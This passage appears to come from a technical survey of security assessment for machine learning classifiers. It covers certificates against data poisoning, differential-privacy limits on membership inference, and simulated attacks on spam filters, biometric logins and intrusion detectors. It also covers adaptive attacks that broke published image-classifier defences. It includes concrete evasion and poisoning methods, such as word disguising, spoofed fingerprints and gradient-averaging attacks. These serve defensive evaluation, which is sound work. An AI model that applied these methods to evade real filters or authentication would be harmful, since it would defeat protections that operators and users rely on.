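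Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an email, with 31 votes for "legitimate", 14 for "spam" and 5 for "newsletter". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, narrowing the gap by two. The certificate is half the gap, rounded down, which here is (31 − 14)/2 = 8.5, or 8 examples. After 8 changes the vote could be 23 to 22, and a ninth could reverse it. If the runner-up would win a tie, the formula first subtracts one vote from the gap, which here still gives 8. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

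With k classifiers, the certificate can never exceed k/2, but a larger k leaves each classifier less training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, splitting the data into 50 parts gave 70.2% accuracy, and at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against nine changes to the training set. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate to five changes. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and 1,200 parts gave 95.9% accuracy and a median certificate of 448 changes out of 60,000 training images.

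This method would work poorly for the invoice company. To certify any prediction against the ring's 1,200 invoices, the company would have to split its training data into at least 2,400 parts. Each part would hold about 100 of the 240,000 invoices, with an average of 0.5 fraudulent ones, so about 60% of the classifiers would be trained without any examples of fraud.

These figures may be due more to the problem than to the method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided that the classifiers need as little data as possible to learn. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains larger certificates against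 changed labels by also analysing how many changes each classifier can withstand. With this analysis, a few large parts work better than very many small ones.

Defenders also point out that the certificates are pessimistic. They let the attacker choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image, although a real attacker has to use one set for all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of a language model's preference data, far more than any certificate from 20 voting models could cover. The attack succeeded in 35.7% of cases against a single model and in 1.5% against the 20 voting models. But the attack came from earlier work, and one designed to defeat voting might succeed more often.

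### Differential privacy as a limit on membership inference

Membership inference is the privacy attack of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits it by making the trained model depend very little on any single record. A training algorithm K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

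Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Training algorithms usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence on the model and adding random noise. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which tends to reduce accuracy.

An attack on membership is a test with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker identifies as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly identifies as members. Applying the definition to the results that lead the attacker to answer "member" gives

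TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that means on average 10 false accusations and at most 27 correct ones. At a false positive rate of 50%, the formula gives 136%, so it sets no limit. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states a second limit that also applies, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), which gives 82% at the same false positive rate.

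The guarantee also limits how sure the attacker can be. According to *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), if δ is zero and the attacker initially assigns membership a 50% probability, the attacker's confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). This limit is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.97% for ε = 8, so an assessor who reads only that a model is "differentially private" learns very little. A model with a large ε may still resist every known attack, but only experiments can provide evidence of that.

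The limit covers one record. If a person contributed ten records to a model with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the guarantee for all ten together has ε = 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The limit also depends on the analysis used to derive it. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) examines a guarantee that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. Under this guarantee, an attacker could identify up to 10.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A sharper analysis of the same training method lowers the limit to 0.92%.

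### What certificates leave open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates against test-time attacks can give users a false sense of security. Such a certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same class, not that the class is correct. If an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate may apply to the wrong answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every input. This is a problem for an operator who relies on certificates for incoming data, but it does not affect certified accuracy on labelled test data, which counts only correct predictions. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search, and they advise owners to keep them from outsiders.

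They also object that the usual distances do not cover many attacks, such as rotating an image. Defenders have responded with certificates for other sets of attacks. *CertMask* (2025) covers an attacker who can change everything within a square patch of up to 3% of an ImageNet photograph. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns camera movements, though these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

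For the invoice classifier, the permitted change differs from feature to feature. Interval methods can handle this because they accept a separate range for each feature. The assessor could let the amount vary from €0 to €5,000 and hold the supplier's age fixed. A proof over ranges this wide may well fail, but a complete verifier would then return feature values that get past the classifier. The assessor would still have to check whether a real invoice could produce those values.

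Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that runs. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result of a calculation. In one common format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that use such differences to detect the hardware or software they run on and then misbehave. Every verifier they tested certified behaviour that the deployed network did not have. This attack requires control over the network's weights, so it matters most for models from outside suppliers. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors within known limits, as a possible remedy.

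Verifiers themselves contain errors. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and another tool 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

The main obstacle for large models is the amount of computation required. Hu and colleagues report that their method scales to two billion parameters and that certified accuracy keeps rising with size, but their networks classify images and need a special design. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for next-word predictions by the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The certificates cover only tiny numerical changes, and certifying a single layer took over a hundred times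 as much computation in the next larger version. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a short program and proved properties of the result for 1,280 prompts, but did not verify the original model.

Current language models can be thousands of times larger, and their attackers write new text instead of making tiny numerical changes. Developers of AI agents therefore also look for guarantees in the software around the model, which can block an action whatever the model outputs.

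## Simulating attacks and measuring the loss of performance

Most classifiers in use are too complicated for an assessor to derive their performance under attack mathematically, and too large to certify. The assessor can still construct the data that a classifier would receive under attack, run the classifier on them and count its errors. Biggio and colleagues proposed a general framework for doing this in 2014.

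### The data model

An attack can change the distribution of the training data, of the test data or of both, so Biggio and colleagues describe the two separately, each with the formula

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) · p(A|Y) · p(X|Y, A).

Y is the true class of a sample, legitimate (L) or malicious (M). A is T if the attacker has manipulated the sample and F if not, and X is the feature vector. The three factors match the three quantities in the attacker's strategy: p(Y) gives the class priors, p(A|Y) the fraction of each class that the attack affects, and p(X|Y, A = T) the features of the manipulated samples. Samples that the attacker leaves alone keep the distribution of the collected data, D. Within each class, the data are therefore a mixture:

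p(X|Y) = p(A = T|Y) · p(X|Y, A = T) + p(A = F|Y) · p_D(X|Y).

The ring of suppliers in the invoice example adds 1,200 genuine invoices to a training set of 238,800 legitimate and 1,200 fraudulent ones. In the resulting training data, p(Y = M) is 1,200/241,200, or 0.498%. The added invoices make up 1,200 of the 240,000 legitimate ones, so p(A = T|L) is 0.5%, and p(A = T|M) is zero. In the test data, p(A = T|M) is 1, because the assessor wants to test the system on fraudulent invoices that all contain the phrase "emergency repair".

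The distribution of the manipulated samples can rarely be written as a formula, so the assessor can instead produce a set of attack samples and draw from it at random. The model can also cover several attacks at once, with a separate A for each. It can include ordinary drift by letting the distribution of the unmanipulated samples change with time.

### Drawing the training and test sets

The assessor begins by splitting the collected data into training and test sets, as for any evaluation. A set that the attack does not touch stays as it is. To build the other one, the assessor chooses its size n and runs this algorithm:

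1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 n times.
3. Draw a class y from p(Y).
4. Draw a from p(A|Y = y), which decides whether this sample is manipulated.
5. Draw a feature vector x from p(X|Y = y, A = a) if that distribution has a formula. Otherwise, pick one at random from the stored samples for this y and a, and leave it there for later draws.
6. Add x, with its label y, to S.
7. After n rounds, return S.

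With n = 10,000, the invoice example yields on average about 50 fraudulent invoices, 50 of the ring's genuine ones and 9,900 others. The number of attack samples varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, which matters when the budget is this small. The assessor can average over several runs or fix the number in advance. Step 5 draws samples with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.

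Techniques devised for one application are used in step 5. The algorithm needs attack samples but does not depend on how the assessor made them. They could be spam padded with Lowd and Meek's good words, or packets blended by the method of Fogla and colleagues. A technique that only alters existing malicious samples in a fixed way cannot produce more distinct attack samples than there were malicious samples.

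Some poisoning techniques need a different order, because each attack sample depends on the current training set, including earlier attack samples. For these, the assessor draws all the pairs of y and a first, fills in the unmanipulated samples, and then adds the attack samples one at a time. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes one such technique. The technique copies a training point, gives it the wrong label and retrains the classifier. It then calculates the direction in which moving the point would most increase the loss on a separate validation set, moves it a small step that way, and repeats until the gain becomes negligible.

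### From scenario to curve

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Define the attack scenario, including the attacker's best strategy.
2. Translate the strategy into the three factors of the data model, for training and test data, and produce attack samples where there is no formula.
3. Split the collected data one or more times and run the algorithm on each split.
4. Train the classifier on each training set, test it on the matching test set, and average the results.

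In their later chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues add that the assessor should repeat the evaluation for other levels of attacker knowledge and capability. Repeating it for a series of attack budgets gives the security evaluation curve.

The left end of the curve, where the attacker's budget is zero, is the result of an ordinary test. The rest of the curve shows performance under attack as the budget grows. If the curves of two classifiers cross, the better choice depends on the attacker's budget, so the designer has to judge whether a real attacker could reach the crossing point. For example, if a company's attackers control only 0.5% of its training data, a collapse at 40% poisoned data hardly matters.

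Biggio and colleagues worked three examples, which fill in the data model as follows.

| | Spam filter | Login by face and fingerprint | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data under attack | Test | Test | Training |
| Share of malicious samples in those data | As collected | As collected | 0% to 50% |
| Manipulated share of malicious samples | All | All | All |
| Manipulated share of legitimate samples | None | None | None |
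| Source of attack samples | Test spam with words added or disguised | Impostors' scores, one replaced by a genuine user's | Copies of the intrusions' features |

### Spam filtering

In the first example, a designer has to choose among eight spam filters. Four are linear support vector machines and four use logistic regression, also called maximum entropy, the method that Lowd and Meek tested. The four filters in each group consider 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words respectively. Biggio and colleagues trained the filters on the first 10,000 emails to arrive in TREC 2007, a public collection, and tested them on the next 10,000.

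The attacker knows every weight and may change up to a set number of words in each spam message, by adding words or by disguising those already there. The filter computes

g(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + w₀,

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs and 0 otherwise, and treats the email as legitimate if g(x) is negative. The best attack goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs. It disguises a word if its weight is positive and the email contains it, and adds it if its weight is negative and the email lacks it.

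Suppose w₀ is −1 and a message contains "cheap" (weight 2) and "pills" (1.5), so g = 2.5. The attacker first disguises "cheap", which lowers g to 0.5. A second change, adding "meeting" (−1.8), lowers g to −1.3, and the filter lets the message through. A third change, disguising "pills", lowers g to −2.8, so the message would pass even if the operator made the threshold somewhat stricter.

Biggio and colleagues measured performance with AUC₁₀%. Changing a filter's threshold to catch more spam also makes it block more legitimate mail. A curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked at each threshold, and AUC₁₀% is the area under the part of this curve where at most 10% of legitimate mail is blocked. A perfect filter scores 0.1, one that guesses at random scores 0.005, and one that catches no spam in this range scores 0.

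Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave no strong reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero after 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every limit on the number of changed words, so the designer should choose it. It probably did best because its weights are spread over more words, so each change has less effect.

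Because the filters are linear, the attack is provably the best one available to this attacker, so the curves show the actual worst case on these test emails for each limit on the number of changes. This assumes that every change takes the same effort and that the spam still works afterwards, but an advertisement with 20 disguised words may no longer sell anything.

The ranking might also change if the attacker doesn't know the weights, just as the ranking of Lowd and Meek's two filters depended on what the spammer could find out. A designer who expects poorly informed spammers should simulate their attacks too.

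### Login by face and fingerprint

Some login systems check both a face and a fingerprint. Many designers believed that an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this belief by simulating impostors who fake only one.

In such a system, each matcher compares the user's face or fingerprint with the stored one and scores their similarity. A fusion rule combines the two scores. The example uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the scores for a genuine user divided by their probability for an impostor. The system accepts the user if the ratio reaches a threshold.

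If the two scores are independent within each class, the ratio is the product of one factor for each trait. Suppose the threshold is 100. An impostor's own face might contribute a factor of 1/20 and a perfect fake fingerprint a factor of 10,000. Their product is 500, so the system accepts the impostor even though the face doesn't match.

The data, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cover 517 people, each with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per matcher. The researchers simulated fakes rather than making them. They assumed that a fake receives the same score as the real trait, and replaced one of each impostor's two scores with that of a randomly chosen genuine user.

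At a threshold that would be reasonable for a fairly secure system, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. The share of impostors accepted rose to 10% with a perfect fake face and to about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. Fake fingerprints have a larger effect because the fingerprint matcher separates genuine users from impostors better than the face matcher does, so the rule relies on it more.

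A designer who accepts this scenario can no longer count on the second trait as an additional safeguard. The system needs either a different fusion rule or a check that the finger or face belongs to a live person. The exact percentages are less certain, because the test set held a fifth of the data and the simulated fakes therefore reused only about 103 genuine scores.

### Tests with real fakes

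Biggio and colleagues already suspected in 2014 that assuming a perfect fake was too pessimistic. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues replaced this assumption with fakes of varying quality. Their "fake strength" is 0 if a fake scores like an impostor's own trait and 1 if it is perfect. As fake strength increases, the mean and standard deviation of the fake scores move proportionally from the impostors' values to the genuine users'. Plotting false acceptance against fake strength gives a security evaluation curve with the quality of the fake as the attack budget.

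They used the same collection of scores. One system was set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors, but it accepted more than half of the impostors with a fake fingerprint once the fake's strength exceeded 0.15. Poor fakes would therefore be enough, if actual fakes behave as they do in the model.

*Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012) tested real spoof attacks. The fake fingerprints came from moulds made with the owners' cooperation, and the fake faces were photographs. Since no collection had both traits for the same people, Akhtar paired faces and fingerprints at random. The table gives the share of fakes that the likelihood ratio rule accepts when it accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

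| Fake trait | Real fakes accepted | Accepted if fakes were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 56.2% | 92.4% |
| Silicone fingerprint | 10.0% | 94.0% |
| Photograph similar to the stored image | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Personal photograph | 0.08% | 0.13% |

For silicone fingerprints, assuming a perfect fake overstated the danger about ninefold. Yet even 10% is a hundred times the rate the operator intended, so the main conclusion of the 2014 example holds. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) also reports that faking one trait can be enough to fool the system, but that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic. Photographs that resembled the stored image, however, scored close to genuine users.

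Overly pessimistic assumptions about attacks can lead to a worse design. Akhtar also tested a version of the likelihood ratio rule that other researchers had designed to withstand perfect fakes. In the experiment with silicone fingerprints, it accepted 9.6% of the fakes instead of 10.0%, but rejected 8.3% of genuine users instead of 4.6%.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, then built a model from nine sets of real fakes. It simulates the score of a fake as

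S_fake = α · S_genuine + (1 − α) · S_impostor,

and draws a new α between 0 and 1 for each fake. If the genuine score is 0.9, the impostor's is 0.1 and α is 0.4, the fake scores 0.42. They sorted the fakes into three levels of risk for each trait. The average α ranged from 0.08 to 0.40 for fingerprints and from 0.38 to 0.91 for faces. The material alone did not settle the level, since silicone fingerprints from a 2009 collection fell into the lowest and those from a 2011 collection into the highest.

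The model was tested on newer fake fingerprints and faces that had not been used to build it, with the threshold set so that the system rejected 2% of genuine users. Under the likelihood ratio rule, the simulation of high-risk fingerprints predicted that the system would accept 41.8% of fakes, and it accepted 37.8% of the new ones. The simulation of high-risk faces predicted 51.8%, but the system accepted only 3.1% of the new fake faces because they were much weaker than the high-risk kind.

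Biggio and colleagues also computed bands for fakes of every strength, and the results for the new fakes almost always fell inside them. This test is lenient because the bands cover nearly the whole range from useless to perfect fakes.

The simulation was meant to help designers choose a fusion rule. The simulated results favored a support vector machine trained on simulated fakes, which had an average false acceptance rate of 14.0%, compared with 17.1% for multiplying the two scores. This average gives half the weight to ordinary impostors and a quarter to each kind of fake. With real fakes, multiplication did better, at 7.1% compared with 9.3%, though both figures varied widely between runs. The trained rule stopped more fake fingerprints, but multiplication stopped far more fake faces, so the designer still has to judge which trait attackers are more likely to fake.

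### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The third example from 2014 concerns an anomaly detector that, like PAYL, judges network packets by their byte frequencies. It learns from traffic that it assumes to be normal, using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. The designer has fixed one parameter, ν, at 0.01, so that at most 1% of the training packets can lie outside the boundary. The remaining choice is γ, which determines how far the influence of each training packet reaches. That influence is

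exp(−γ · distance²).

At a distance of 3, the RBF kernel equals 0.01 for γ = 0.5 and 0.91 for γ = 0.01. A large γ thus produces a narrow peak around each training packet, and a small γ produces a smooth surface.

To make later intrusions look normal, the attacker sends packets with the same byte counts while the detector is collecting training data. The attacker can make these packets harmless by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion, which destroys its function but leaves the counts unchanged. The researchers could therefore simulate the attack by copying the feature vectors of the intrusions, without building real packets. This shortcut would fail for a detector that also uses the order of the bytes.

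The detector was trained on 20,000 normal packets from one day and tested on 20,000 from the next, together with 205 packets from real intrusions. The attacker's share of the training data was raised from 0% to 50%. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 had a slightly higher AUC₁₀% than γ = 0.01. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, it already performed worse than γ = 0.01, which declined only slightly and only after the attacker's share exceeded 30%. Unless the designer can rule out an attacker who controls 1% of the training data, γ = 0.01 is the better choice, although it is slightly less accurate in normal use.

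In this training set, 1% is about 200 packets and 30% is about 8,600. The 1% threshold depends on how many intrusions the researchers tested. Drawing 200 packets at random from the 205 intrusions puts exact copies of more than 60% of them in the training data. An attacker preparing a single intrusion might need far fewer packets.

For γ = 0.01, AUC₁₀% measures how well the detector ranks packets when somebody chooses the alarm threshold afterwards, using correctly labelled traffic. The detector's own learned boundary is less reliable. If 30% of the training packets come from the attacker and at most 1% of all training packets can lie outside the boundary, at least 29 of every 30 attack packets lie inside it. The detector would then accept intrusions with the same byte counts as those packets. This smoother setting therefore protects an operator only if the operator sets the threshold on traffic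 known to be clean.

### Limits of the framework

Biggio and colleagues say their framework is limited because the results depend on the data and because it offers only high-level guidance on how to simulate an attack.

The biometric experiments show how much the results of a simulation can depend on the data. In both the 2014 example and Akhtar's, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. A perfect fake face raised this rate to 10% in the 2014 example and to at most 0.17% in Akhtar's. Akhtar's face matcher was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so the rule gave little weight to faces. A designer has to repeat the simulation with the matchers and users of their own system rather than rely on either figure.

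The framework requires the assessor to specify which features the attacker can change, but the assessor has to supply the knowledge this takes, such as that shuffling bytes leaves their counts unchanged or that latex makes a better fake finger than alginate. Collecting such knowledge can take years. The researchers needed the nine sets of actual fakes to replace the single assumption that fakes are perfect.

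### What simulation and derivation tell a designer about poisoning

The intrusion detector can be compared with the one that Kloft and Laskov analysed mathematically, since both learn from web traffic. By their formula, an attacker who controls 1% of the traffic can move the mean by only 0.01 radii on average, too little for any of the exploits they tested. An attacker who controls 30% can move it by 0.43 radii, more than enough for all of them. In the simulation, the support vector machine with γ = 0.01 had lost almost no performance at 30%.

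These results don't show that the support vector machine is more secure. Kloft and Laskov's figure assumes an attacker who gains the most at every step and can continue indefinitely, whereas the simulated attacker copies some packets into the training data once. A better designed attack might do much more damage with the same share of the training data. The detectors also use different features, and Kloft and Laskov measured whether one chosen exploit gets through, while the simulation measured how well the detector ranks all 205 intrusions.

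The designer also cannot transfer the derived limit to the support vector machine. Kloft and Laskov note that their detector is the special case of a closely related method in which every training point has the same weight. A support vector machine with ν = 0.01 can give most points no weight, so their formula for the movement of the mean does not apply.

In the simulation, the collapse of the curve for γ = 0.5 is enough to reject that setting, because one successful attack on realistic data shows that it is vulnerable. The nearly flat curve for γ = 0.01 shows only that this particular attack had little effect.

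The designer can use the derivation to calculate how much of the traffic an attacker can control before a given exploit gets through. The derivation does not help in choosing γ, a parameter the simple detector does not have. A designer who needs such a limit can use the simple detector and keep any attacker's share of the traffic below about 5%. A designer who prefers the support vector machine should set γ = 0.01 and look for stronger attacks on it before relying on the 30% figure.

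## Checking that the simulated attack was strong enough

The intrusion detector with γ = 0.01 lost almost no performance in the 2014 simulation. As with any failed attack, we can't tell from this result alone whether the detector was secure or the attack was weak.

Random tests cannot replace a strong attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

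The best evidence on how such assessments go wrong comes from image classification, because researchers in that field have repeatedly attacked one another's published defences.

### Robust accuracy and projected gradient descent

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has made the most damaging change the budget allows. Assessors estimate it by running an attack and counting the inputs that are still classified correctly. Unlike certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy, this estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors.

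Assessors who run several attacks should count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right, attack A fools it on images 1 to 30, and attack B fools it on images 21 to 50. Its accuracy on these images is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% when an image must withstand both.

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It raises the classifier's loss on the image by following the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε brightness levels, the attack works as follows:

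1. Start from a random image within ε levels of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient for every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by α levels in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε levels from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))),

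where L is the loss and y the correct class. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel with an original brightness of 120 can take values from 112 to 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. A faster but much weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step.

PGD can fail against a vulnerable network for several reasons. The gradient may be zero or point in a useless direction, the attack may stop too early, or the loss may not measure what the attacker wants. The assessor may also have attacked only part of the system.

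### Two rounds of re-evaluation

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting attacked images, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had reported, but not proved, that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the inputs that fool the network. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

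Some of the seven had shattered gradients. For example, one defence compressed or rebuilt each image before classifying it, using steps that have no gradient. The attacker can run the whole defence as usual but calculate the gradient as if these steps returned the image unchanged. This approximation works because the steps have to return a similar image, or the classifier would fail on ordinary images too. The strongest versions of this defence had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

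Other defences had stochastic gradients, which change at random from one calculation to the next. One defence resized and padded every image at random, and its designers had called an attack on all the random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of patterns, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when the defence passes the image through a very long chain of calculations. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image, had a reported accuracy of 46%. Its accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker left the chain out of the gradient calculation.

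The two remaining defences used adversarial training, in which the designer trains the network on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its designers had reported.

By 2020, nearly all papers on defences included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The 13 were not a random sample, since the researchers chose them to illustrate different ideas. But the researchers reported every defence they chose, and the designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked.

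One of the 13 was a detector called "The Odds are Odd", which adds noise to an image and raises an alarm if the class scores change in an unusual way. Its designers had tested it with PGD averaged over the noise, and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. But PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, which set off the alarm. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then detected 17% of attacks or fewer. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, it detected none.

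### One defence, from 50% to 0.16%

Another of the 13, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU step in a network with one that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 0.9, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.52, the layer's output jumps to 0.9, 0, 0.52 and 0. The designers wanted these jumps because a gradient describes the network's behavior only up to the next jump. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, they reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% with adversarial training and 13.1% without it.

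Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a single direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient on one flat stretch gave no information about the next. They therefore averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without.

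The original test had missed this for several reasons:

- The designers' black-box test used attacks developed on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind. Such attacks often fail, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly inside. The designers did not try attacks that query the defended network itself.
- Their gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted from another point.
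- Some of their attacks minimised the Euclidean length of the change, although the budget limited the change to each pixel. These attacks should have done clearly worse than those designed for the right budget, but the results were often within a few percentage points.
- They did not plot accuracy against the attack budget, which might have exposed the problem.

The defence had even lowered accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training without the defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost the same budget.

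The successful attack needs about two million gradient calculations per image. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence deserves no credit for making attacks slower, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds. This is reasonable when the attacker has a copy of the model. An attacker who can submit only 24 invoices a year could not run such an attack, but then the protection comes from the limit on queries rather than from the defence.

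### Four checks on a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist based on earlier failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) then introduced six indicators that a program can calculate while the attack runs. Four of the checks apply to almost any attack.

The best attack cannot become less successful as the budget grows, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 levels can still make any change of up to 8 levels. If the success rate falls at some point on the security evaluation curve as the budget increases, the attack is faulty. A curve that stays flat over a large increase in the budget is also suspicious.

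**An attack with an unlimited budget must succeed.** An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with one from another class. Even changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. An attack that still fails on some images under these conditions is not working properly.

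Pintor and colleagues run this check on ten images and flag the assessment if the attack fails on any of them. The attack failed on all ten when they tested defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network so confident that the gradient becomes numerically useless. The original test had found a robust accuracy of 95%, but this fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues calculated the gradient from the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. An assessor could check the 2014 poisoning attack in the same way, by raising the attacker's share of the training data beyond 50% until the intrusion detector fails.

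**White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box ones.** An attacker with full knowledge can also run any black-box attack, so if the black-box attack finds more errors, the white-box attack has missed some, usually because the gradient is obfuscated.

The designers of thermometer encoding, one of the 2018 defences, had published such a result without drawing this conclusion. Their defence turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, but images prepared on a different network reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training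 achieves alone.

For the same reason, an attack with many steps must beat one with a single step, and a gradient attack must beat random guessing. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeds.

**The attack must have converged.** If doubling the number of steps noticeably raises the success rate, the attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with a budget of 8 levels usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

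Pintor and colleagues measure convergence by how much the best value of the attacker's objective still improved in the last ten steps. They flag the attack if that is at least 1% of the total improvement. For example, they would flag an attack whose objective improved by 4 points in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, because 0.2 is 5% of 4. A defence that combines several deliberately different networks had a reported accuracy of 48% after ten steps of PGD, but its accuracy fell to 0% after 100 steps.

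The remaining indicators detect more specific faults. Two of them check for missing and unstable gradients on a few images before the main attack, so that the assessor can fix any problem first. Another detects a programming error in four widely used software libraries, whose versions of PGD returned the last image the attack had produced even if only an earlier one had fooled the network. The sixth indicator compares the network that the assessor attacked with the one that the owner uses. The designers of a defence based on JPEG compression had attacked the network without the compression step, and 78% of the altered images fooled that network but not the defended one.

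An attack can pass every check and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bug but cannot prove that a program has none. Some researchers have ignored such caveats. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues had become a standard test for obfuscated gradients, although a defence that adds random noise inside the network can obfuscate gradients without showing these signs.

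### Standardised attacks

If every designer tunes their own attack, nobody can compare the results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) therefore built AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. They had also found two weaknesses in ordinary PGD.

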